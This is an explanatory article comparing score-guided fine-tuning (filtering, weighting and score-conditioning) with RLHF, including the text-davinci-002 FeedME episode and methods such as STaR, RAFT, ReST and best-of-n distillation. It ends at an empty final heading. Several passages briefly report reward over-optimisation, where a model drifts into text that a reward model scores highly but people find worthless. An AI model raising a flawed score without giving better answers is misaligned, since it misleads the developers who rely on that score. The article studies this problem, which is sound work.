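# Score-guided fine-tuning of language models compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

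## Training a language model on scored answers

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In post-training, the developers adjust it so that it follows instructions and answers in the way they want. In much of post-training, people, a learned model or a program score the language model's answers, and the developers use those scores to adjust the language model.

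Developers can train a language model on scored answers in two ways. In score-guided fine-tuning (a description, not a standard name), the score determines which texts the model trains on, how much weight each text gets or what label it carries. The training is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score acts as a reward. The model writes answers, a second model fitted to human judgements scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to raise its expected score.

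### The case of text-davinci-002

Outsiders can easily confuse the two methods. In 2022 OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-002, a model it had trained with a method called FeedME. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Many people thought the model had been trained with RLHF and attributed its behavior to RLHF.

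On January 27, 2022, OpenAI introduced a group of models called InstructGPT in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. It named RLHF as its "core technique" for training them and made them the default on its API. A footnote added that the deployed versions used "a similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe later. In March, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gave the full RLHF recipe for models also called InstructGPT. Readers who put the two together mistakenly concluded that the models on the API were the ones in the paper.

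"Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" described how little text-davinci-002's outputs varied and mistakenly attributed this to RLHF. The error was plausible because, in theory, reinforcement learning should concentrate a model's probability on a few high-reward answers, so narrow outputs looked like evidence of it. A correction posted in late 2022, "Update to Mysteries of mode collapse", withdrew the explanation but kept the observations. Its author recalled discussing the model for months with dozens of people, none of whom questioned the attribution.

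OpenAI's "model index for researchers", a page of API models and their training methods, settled the matter by listing text-davinci-002 under FeedME and text-davinci-003 under reinforcement learning. A Chinese translation of the index on cfanz.cn expands FeedME as "feedback made easy" and lists no close match on the API for the InstructGPT paper's 175-billion-parameter RLHF model. Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, confirmed the difference in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28 and had trained it against a reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the same algorithm as in the InstructGPT paper. The date of the index is less certain. A participant in a later dispute dated it to October 2022, but the version that readers quoted already listed text-davinci-003, so that version is unlikely to predate late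 November.

That dispute began in February 2025, under the heading *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*. One side said OpenAI had definitively lied. The other replied that it had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and it did little to correct the misunderstanding. The second account fits the record better because the footnote did disclose a different method, though "slightly different" was an inadequate description of a method that used no reinforcement learning.

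Scale had text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 classify 250 Yelp reviews. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. With no examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002. It also wrote summaries about 65% longer. These differences can't be attributed to the training method alone because, according to the index, OpenAI trained its models on whatever data was best at the time, so the data may have differed too.

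### Probabilities and the supervised loss

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, a model π gives

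π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model answers a prompt by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over answers a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to large language models, also uses the term. Training shifts probability from some answers to others.

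Supervised fine-tuning starts from a set of prompts with answers to imitate. For each pair it computes the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −log π(y | x),

which is the sum of −log of each token's probability, and then changes the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. Suppose an answer has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The answer's probability is 0.1 and its loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.33. Over a whole training set, the average loss is lowest when the model produces answers in the same proportions as the set contains them.

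This formula doesn't take quality into account. Training treats good and poor answers the same way if both are in the set, and an answer outside the set loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. The score can therefore affect training only if it is used to select, weight or label the texts. FeedME used it to select them.

### Where the scores come from

People are the oldest source of scores. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Rankings avoid a problem that Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, where people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons carried almost as much information as scores. Comparisons are also noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best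 of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The InstructGPT labelers, choosing between two answers, agreed 72.6% of the time.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict it. They take a language model and replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train the model on human comparisons so that the difference between two answers' rewards gives the log odds that a labeler prefers the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, because only the differences matter.

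The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results for summaries. Its larger reward model agreed with a labeler on 69.7% of pairs, compared with 70.8% for a second labeler and 56.9% for a rule that always picks the longer summary. A reward model can thus agree with a labeler almost as often as another labeler does on the kind of text it was built for. These figures do not cover the unfamiliar text that a model may produce as training raises its reward.

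Some answers can be scored without human judgement by a verifier, a program that checks an answer, such as by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. It usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. According to Narozniak, Biau and colleagues, in *Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving*, developers of reasoning models typically combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from such checkable rewards. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the same loop with a "grader" in place of the verifier, and recommends it for tasks on which independent experts agree. (The guide abbreviates the method to RFT, which elsewhere stands for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a supervised method.) Reinforcement learning against a verifier is not strictly RLHF, because it uses no model of human judgement, but it can use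 the same algorithms, and much recent evidence on how reinforcement learning compares with supervised training comes from it.

### RLHF in outline

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, and a team of about 40 contractors.

1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with the supervised loss, using about 13,000 prompts.
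2. Reward model. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the reward model learned from all of them.
3. Policy optimisation. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, for which no human labels existed. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the model to raise the scores.

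A penalty in the third step grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model can learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people find worthless. In a test with an automatic sentiment score, Ziegler and colleagues had found that the further they let the model drift, the higher its reward and the less natural its text. Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's answers.

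Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the model that had stopped after the first step, supervised training on demonstrations, in 73%. The second figure is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning over supervised training than it seems, because the RLHF model had also learned from the contractors' rankings. A fairer comparison would have been with a FeedME-style model that used those same judgements to choose its training text, but the paper's baselines did not include one.

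OpenAI continued to use supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses as the first step of post-training after the models of 2022. It described this step when explaining how it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Comparisons between the two methods use a few measures of how a model distributes probability and how much training has changed the model. The first two are in nats because they use natural logarithms.

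Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible answers, measures how spread out a distribution is. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one answer has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it depends on their order: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). If a model that chose evenly between two answers comes to choose the first 90% of the time, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.37 nats, and that of the old from the new is 0.51 nats. The penalty in RLHF uses the divergence of the new distribution from the old, averaged over answers from the model in training.

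Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves each problem on 20% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest has the same average pass@1, but its pass@10 is also 20%, because extra attempts never solve a problem that the first one missed.

### What a 7/7 threshold discards

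FeedME used ratings on a seven-point scale to select samples for training. It included samples rated 7 at full weight and excluded all others. It would exclude both a summary rated 6 because of one clumsy phrase and an invented summary rated 1, so neither would affect the model. If all seven ratings were equally common, each would carry 1.95 nats of information, while knowing only whether a rating was 7 would carry 0.41 nats, about a fifth as much.

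The gate discards some score differences that are just noise, because people assign absolute numbers inconsistently and many answers scored 6 could have been scored 7 on another day. It also discards the difference between a 6 and a 1, which is too large to explain this way. A reward model can give those two answers quite different numbers, and RLHF then pushes the model by different amounts.

However, the coarseness comes from the threshold, which supervised training does not require. A developer could give the answer rated 6 nearly as much weight as the one rated 7. A verifier's score has only two values, so keeping the correct answers and dropping the rest loses none of the score's information.

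Researchers disagree about where the boundary between the two families lies. Some count repeated fine-tuning on a model's own best-rated answers as a form of reinforcement learning, and others find that usage confusing. This disagreement over terms involves three underlying questions. Do score-guided fine-tuning and RLHF pursue different objectives, or the same objective in different ways? Do they produce different models from the same starting point and scores? Does any difference matter for safety, especially when the score is flawed and a model can raise it without giving better answers?

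## Filtering and weighting answers by their score

Filtered fine-tuning is the simplest form of score-guided fine-tuning. A developer samples answers from a model, discards those with low scores and trains on the rest. FeedME did this with human ratings. Most later methods use a reward model or a verifier instead. One round has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
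2. Score every answer.
3. Keep the answers that score above a threshold, or the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Train on the kept answers with the supervised loss, then stop or return to step 1 with the new model.

In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert ranks the method among the most widely used and least documented in the field. He suggests training a second model on answers picked at random from the same pool, a control that few descriptions include. If the model trained on high-scoring answers does no better than the second, the selection contributed nothing.

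The method is also called rejection sampling, a term from statistics for drawing from a convenient distribution and accepting each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering with a verifier fits this definition when the reasoning determines the final answer. The acceptance probability is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, so the kept answers are samples from the model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Keeping the best of n graded answers does not fit the definition, because whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers in the group.

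### Expert iteration and STaR

The loop predates its use on language models. In expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017, a search procedure finds better outputs than the model would produce on its own, and supervised training then teaches the model to produce them directly. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) treat filtered fine-tuning as the same two-step process, with plain sampling in place of the search.

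Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew on expert iteration for *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, questions with known final answers and had it write out its reasoning, always taking the most probable next token. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process. On its own, this loop stalls because questions the model fails add nothing to the training set. For those questions, they therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

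In preliminary trials, Singh and colleagues found that the hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, and Yao and colleagues saw the same problem. Researchers still use STaR as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) compares its own method with STaR and finds that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Choices that change the result

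The rule for selecting answers determines which prompts the training covers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt keeps answers scoring 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best answers overall keeps answers scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

When scores come from a reward model, there is good reason to select answers within each prompt. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their training doesn't give scores for different prompts a common zero. A single threshold might therefore keep every answer to one prompt and none to another for reasons unrelated to quality. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) ranks the answers to each prompt and keeps only the best, which also makes the result independent of the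 scale of the rewards. The drawback is that a prompt with only bad answers still contributes one of them.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, filter samples with a score threshold that they raise in stages. They tested the method on machine translation, scoring translations with a learned metric. A "Grow" step samples translations and adds them to the original human ones. Several "Improve" steps then train on smaller, higher-scoring subsets of the same samples, with thresholds that rise to as much as 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so the procedure uses each batch several times. On German-to-English translation, the average reward, out of 100, rose from 70.9 for the supervised baseline to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. These gains are weak evidence of better translations because the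 same metric selected the training data. Human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the baseline's, which is stronger evidence.

Limiting the number of answers kept per prompt counteracts a bias towards easy problems. With 32 attempts at each problem, a model produces about 29 correct answers to a problem it solves 90% of the time and fewer than two to one it solves 5% of the time. Without a cap, training would give the easy problem about 18 times the weight of the hard one. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 answers per problem, which would reduce that ratio to about 6. Yao and colleagues instead vary the number of attempts according to how often the model succeeds at each prompt and how large the resulting gradients are. They report that training converges two to four times faster than with the same number of attempts at every prompt.

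Near-duplicates are a related problem. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced the name RFT for a single round of filtering, which they tested on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned model, kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on these and the human-written solutions. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53 correct solutions per problem, about five of them distinct, and its accuracy rose from 35.9% with human solutions alone to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions per problem but fewer than three distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Adding solutions pooled from the smaller models did improve it, which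 supports the paper's explanation that the variety of solutions matters more than their number.

Methods that run several rounds also differ in which model they train each round. Continuing from the latest model accumulates changes, including any that suit only the training problems, whereas restarting from the original model carries over only the improved data. Singh and colleagues compared the two on programming problems. Accuracy on problems like those in training was similar, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Methods that continue from the latest model can limit the accumulated changes in other ways. ReST lowers the learning rate at each step and keeps the original data in the mixture. RAFT can subtract a penalty from each score before ranking, which grows with the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under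 the starting model.

Training for more epochs, or passes over the kept answers, makes the model match those answers more closely. Too many passes over a small set make the model memorize particular answers. Gulcehre et al. and Singh et al. therefore end each training step when the reward on held-out prompts stops rising.

Extra rounds can overfit in the same way. Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, improved over three rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 training examples. On APPS, with 2,342 introductory programming problems, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. To check whether repeating rounds helps beyond providing more samples, they ran one round on MATH with three times as many samples. It reached 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. These differences are small, and training was too expensive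 to repeat the runs and measure how much of them is due to chance.

The table sets out how the named language-model methods made these choices.

| Method | Source of scores | Answers sampled per prompt | Answers kept | Model trained each round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Known final answer | One, plus one with a hint after a failure | Correct ones | Original | Until accuracy levels off |
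| RFT | Known final answer and a check of the arithmetic | 100 | Correct ones, one per list of equations | Original | One |
| RAFT | Reward model | K, set by the developer | Highest-scoring one | Latest | Until the reward levels off |
| ReST | Learned translation metric | Many | Those above a rising threshold | Latest | One or two Grow steps, several Improve steps in each |
| ReST-EM | Known final answer or program tests | 32 or 64 | Correct ones, at most 10 | Original | Up to three |

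The names of later methods don't reliably indicate how they work. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial answers, but then has the model write new continuations and trains on those with reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

### Weighting instead of discarding

Score-weighted fine-tuning keeps every answer and multiplies its loss by a weight that depends on its score r:

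loss = −w(r) log π(y | x), with w(r) ≥ 0.

Filtering with a threshold sets the weight w(r) to 1 for scores r above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. Setting w(r) = r uses the raw score as the weight. Setting w(r) = exp(r/β) gives reward-weighted regression, which researchers first used to control robots. The constant β is positive, and a smaller β makes the weights favour high scores more strongly.

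If the answers come from a model π₀, and training has enough of them to reach the lowest possible loss, the new model is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) w(r) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average weight of π₀'s answers to the prompt. Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by its weight and rescales the results to sum to one.

Singh and colleagues justify repeating this step with expectation-maximisation (the "EM" in ReST-EM), a statistical method for fitting a model with hidden variables. Suppose each answer succeeds with a probability proportional to its weight. The log of the model's overall chance of success then has a lower bound that depends on the model and on a second distribution over answers. The first step holds the model fixed and raises the bound by setting the second distribution to the reweighted one above. The second step holds that distribution fixed and raises the bound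 by training the model to match it. If both steps are exact, the bound never falls between rounds. Real training only approximates them, which is how a second round could make APPS results worse.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their scores are 2, 5, 7 and 7. The table shows the result of each rule if training reached its target exactly.

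| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.90 | 0 |
| Weight by raw score | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 4.95 | 0.13 |
| Best of 4 samples | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 5.99 | 0.56 |
| Weight by exp(r), β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 6.60 | 1.01 |
| Keep only 7s | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.00 | 1.61 |

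Keeping only the answers that score 7 retains a fifth of the model's probability, so each remaining answer becomes five times as likely and the KL divergence is ln 5 = 1.61 nats. For any threshold, the divergence is −ln of the share of probability kept. If a verifier keeps only correct answers, the divergence is 0.11 nats on a problem that the model already solves 90% of the time and 3.00 nats on one that it solves 5% of the time.

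Raw-score weights have the mildest effect. A's weight is 2 and B's is 5, so A becomes less likely and B becomes the most likely answer, although it doesn't have the top score. Each repetition multiplies the probabilities by the scores again, and after ten rounds the two answers that score 7 have 95% of the probability between them. C and D have equal scores, so every rule in the table keeps their ratio at the starting model's 3 to 1.

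Raw weights also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to all four scores would change the weights to 12, 15, 17 and 17, and the new model would give A a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.26. This is a serious problem with a reward model, because its scores have no fixed zero. Exponential weights avoid the problem within a prompt. Adding 10 multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. Across prompts, the factor cancels only if the developer divides each weight by the average for its prompt.

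The exponential rule has a second advantage, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The distribution proportional to π₀ exp(r/β) is also the one that maximises the usual RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀.

### Why the weights must not be negative

A probability is at most 1, so −log π(y | x) is never negative, and multiplying it by a non-negative weight keeps the loss at or above zero. With a negative weight, the loss has no lower bound. If the weight is −1, the loss is log π(y | x), which is −2.3 when the answer's probability is 0.1, −6.9 when it is 0.001, and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training could keep reducing the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely, even if that damaged the rest of the model. Policy-gradient methods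 do use negative weights, so they need other restraints.

Because of the floor, training cannot directly make a bad answer less likely. Under raw-score weighting, the model is trained to imitate even A, which has a score of 2.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that supervised training on correct answers also maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Suppose a verifier scores answers 1 or 0, and let u be an answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model produced it. The new expected reward is the average of u times the score over the original samples. Supervised training replaces u with log u in this average, and the lower bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. The bound is exact when u = 1 and loosens as the model changes.

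In the four-answer example, the bound loosens quickly. If only answers scoring 7 count as correct, the starting model's expected reward and the bound are both 0.2. Complete filtering raises u to 5 for both C and D, but 1 + log u rises only to 2.61. As a result, the expected reward rises to 1 while the bound rises only to 0.52. Sampling again from the new model resets u to 1 and makes the bound exact, which is one argument for running several rounds.

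### How far best-of-n moves a model

Best-of-n sampling produces n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Used this way it changes no parameters, but its output follows a distribution of its own, and RAFT trains on samples from that distribution. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original model's is at most

log n − (n−1)/n.

The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

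The formula follows from ranking the answers. Suppose that each possible answer has negligible probability and that no two have the same score. Let q be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. For a single random answer, q is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, q has density n qⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the log of this density over best-of-n answers. It equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log q, and that average is −1/n.

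Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. They showed that the gap can be large using a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula grows without limit. In the four-answer example, the true divergence for n = 4 is 0.56 nats, and it can never exceed 1.61 nats, the divergence from keeping only the 7s. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among its n samples, which is usual for long open-ended text but not for short answers or for models that often repeat an answer.

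Beirami and colleagues also show that the best-of-n answer can beat a single answer from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64. Going from 4 samples to 64 raises this limit by 18 percentage points, but multiplies the sampling compute by 16 and the KL bound by five. The same scorer selects the answers and determines which answer wins, so a high win rate does not rule out over-optimisation.

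### Training a model to reproduce best-of-n output

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute because every reply requires generating and scoring n answers. Best-of-n distillation trains a model to produce the same distribution of answers in a single attempt. The direct way is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples, as in one round of RAFT, and Meta used best-of-n outputs in this way for Llama 2. With enough samples, this minimises KL(target‖model), where the target is the best-of-n distribution. This divergence is large if the model rarely produces answers that the target often produces, but it rises only slightly if the model gives some probability to answers that the target avoids.

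The opposite divergence, KL(model‖target), penalises those stray answers heavily. To compute it, a developer needs the target's probability for any answer the model in training produces. Beirami and colleagues give this probability as Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a random answer from the original model scores no higher than this one, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For B in the example, F is 0.8 and G is 0.5, so best-of-4 returns B with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.35. With a real language model, developers have to estimate F and G from further scored samples.

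*BOND* (2024) trains on a mixture of the two divergences. In tests with n = 4 and n = 16, an equal mixture reduced both, while training on either one alone did less well on the other. The mixture also raised the rank of the trained model's answers among the original model's answers much more than KL(target‖model) alone did. BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution.

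Because F and G depend only on the order of the scores, changing a reward model's scale doesn't change the target. In this respect, best-of-n distillation resembles RAFT more than score-weighted fine-tuning. The fixed n also limits the method. At n = 4, the example's target still gives 0.35 to B, so even a perfectly trained model would do the same.

### Scoring steps instead of whole answers

All these methods give one weight to an entire answer. When a mistake happens to lead to the right result, the model learns the mistake too. The filter also discards all the correct lines of a solution that goes wrong only in the last one. The problem gets worse as answers get longer, and it is especially serious for agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps by running commands and editing files.

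In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each step its own weight. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts from a public collection of about 25,000 attempts by an agent to repair software, 61% of which had failed. A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled each step of the failed attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful. The harmful steps stayed in the text as context but had a weight of zero in the loss, so the student model could learn how an agent recovers from an error without learning to make it. Labelling the failed attempts cost $660.

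The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then attempted the SWE-bench Verified problems, in which an agent must repair real code so that its tests pass. The table gives average success rates over seven runs.

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| All 10,000 attempts, every step | 28.5% |
| The 5,000 successful attempts only (RFT) | 30.9% |
| All 10,000 attempts, harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

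Most of the gain over the original model came simply from imitating the agent. The two models trained on all 10,000 attempts differed only in masking, which added 3.7 points. Masking beat ordinary filtering by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), but that advantage reflects both finer labels and twice as many training examples. It is also close to the 1.1-point average difference that Slinko and colleagues found between models trained identically from different random seeds, so they repeated the training on failed attempts alone. Three models trained on every step averaged 28.5%, and two trained with masking averaged 29.7%, which makes it more likely that the benefit of masking is real, though small.

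Claude's labels were poor. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not harmful. Better labels might improve the result, but scoring individual steps requires a judge that can tell which ones matter, while the tests alone are enough to score a whole attempt.

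## Telling the model the score during training

Filtering discards low-scoring answers, and weighting makes the model imitate them less. Score-conditioned training keeps every answer at full weight but puts its score in front of it, so the model learns what answers with each score look like. A developer takes four steps:

1. Score a set of answers, which may come from the model or from another source.
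2. Put each answer's score before it, either as a number or as a special token for a band of scores, such as the top fifth.
3. Train on all the answers with the supervised loss, which is now −log π(y | x, c), where c is the score or token.
4. When using the model, put the highest score or band before the answer.

The training itself doesn't favour good answers. The preference for them enters only in step 4.

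### From game-playing agents to language models

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the idea for agents that act over many steps. Many reinforcement learning methods predict the reward that will follow an action. Upside-down reinforcement learning instead takes the desired reward and a time limit as input, and outputs an action. Any past behaviour can then serve as a correct example. If an agent earned 3 points in 10 steps, its actions show how to do that, even if 3 points is a poor result.

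*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. In a small environment, counting past episodes is enough. Among those with the same situation, time limit and reward, the probability of an action is the share in which the agent took it. In larger environments, a neural network approximates these counts. The algorithm alternates between training and collecting new episodes, and it also filters by keeping only the best episodes so far.

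In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The model reads a sequence listing the reward still to come, the situation and the action at each step. When using the model, the developer sets a target total reward and subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to language models and added repeated sampling. It sorts the model's scored texts into equal-sized bands and gives each band its own token. After training the model on all the bands, it samples new texts under the top band's token, adds them to the pool and sorts again. A penalty of KL(original model ‖ current model) keeps the model near its starting point, whereas RLHF uses the reverse order.

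Lu and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic with Quark, using five bands of scores from Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity classifier. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, measured by how well a larger model predicted it. Human raters saw less difference between the two methods. On prompts like those in training, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On creative-writing prompts, the figures were 15% and 8%. These tests cover narrow properties of short texts. AlpacaFarm later tested reward conditioning on general instructions.

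SteerLM (2023) replaced the single score with ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a model trained on human ratings labels a large set of existing answers, and a language model then learns to produce answers with specified ratings. *HelpSteer* applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using nine labels.

### Labels during pretraining

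*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied labels from the start of pretraining. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text or code, and put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line. The scores came from programs, despite the paper's title: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a checker of Python style. The researchers compared this method, called conditional training, with ordinary pretraining, filtering, two kinds of score-weighting, and a loss that directly lowers the probability of bad text.

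Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also did well, and beat conditional training on Python style, but on personal information and Python style it moved the model furthest from a more capable reference model, which Korbak and colleagues took as a sign of lost ability. The two weighting methods barely improved the scores and also reduced the model's ability. Conditional training gave one of the best trade-offs between score and ability on all three tasks, though filtering did better on HumanEval's programming problems.

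Applying the labels early also helped. On personal information, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. The best fine-tuning method scored 0.0018 when it used the labels for the second half of training and 0.0023 when it used them for only about the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results weren't competitive, so the experiment doesn't show how conditional training compares with well-tuned RLHF. The same programs produced the training labels and the final scores, so over-optimisation is possible. The models were also still vulnerable to hostile prompts, and their text got steadily worse over ten rounds of searching for such prompts.

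These numbers are dated and come from models far smaller than current ones. Korbak and colleagues cite one larger test, in which Google labelled a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text and got good results on toxicity. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added to the theory of score-conditioning for agents, which is relevant to the failures described below, but they don't provide newer figures for language models.

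### Why asking for the top score amounts to filtering

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, Bayes' rule gives the conditioned model exactly:

π(y | x, c) = π₀(y | x) P(c | x, y) / P(c | x).

Here π₀ is the source of the answers, P(c | x, y) is the chance that answer y receives score c, and P(c | x) is the chance that a random answer from π₀ receives that score. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for agents, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to several rewards at once. The formula is the reweighting formula for score-weighted fine-tuning, with P(c | x, y) as the weight.

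In the four-answer example, only C and D score 7, and their starting probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05. For a request of 7, A and B have weight 0 while C and D have weight 1, so P(7 | x) is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. C therefore gets probability 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and D gets 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

| Score requested | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or above, as one band | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
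| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row is the distribution that results from keeping only the 7s, because the training loss is a sum with one term for each score, and the term for answers that scored 7 is the filtered loss. If a model had separate parameters for each score, training would produce one filtered model per score. Real models share parameters across scores, so what a model learns from answers with one score affects its behaviour at other scores.

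### Where the two methods still differ

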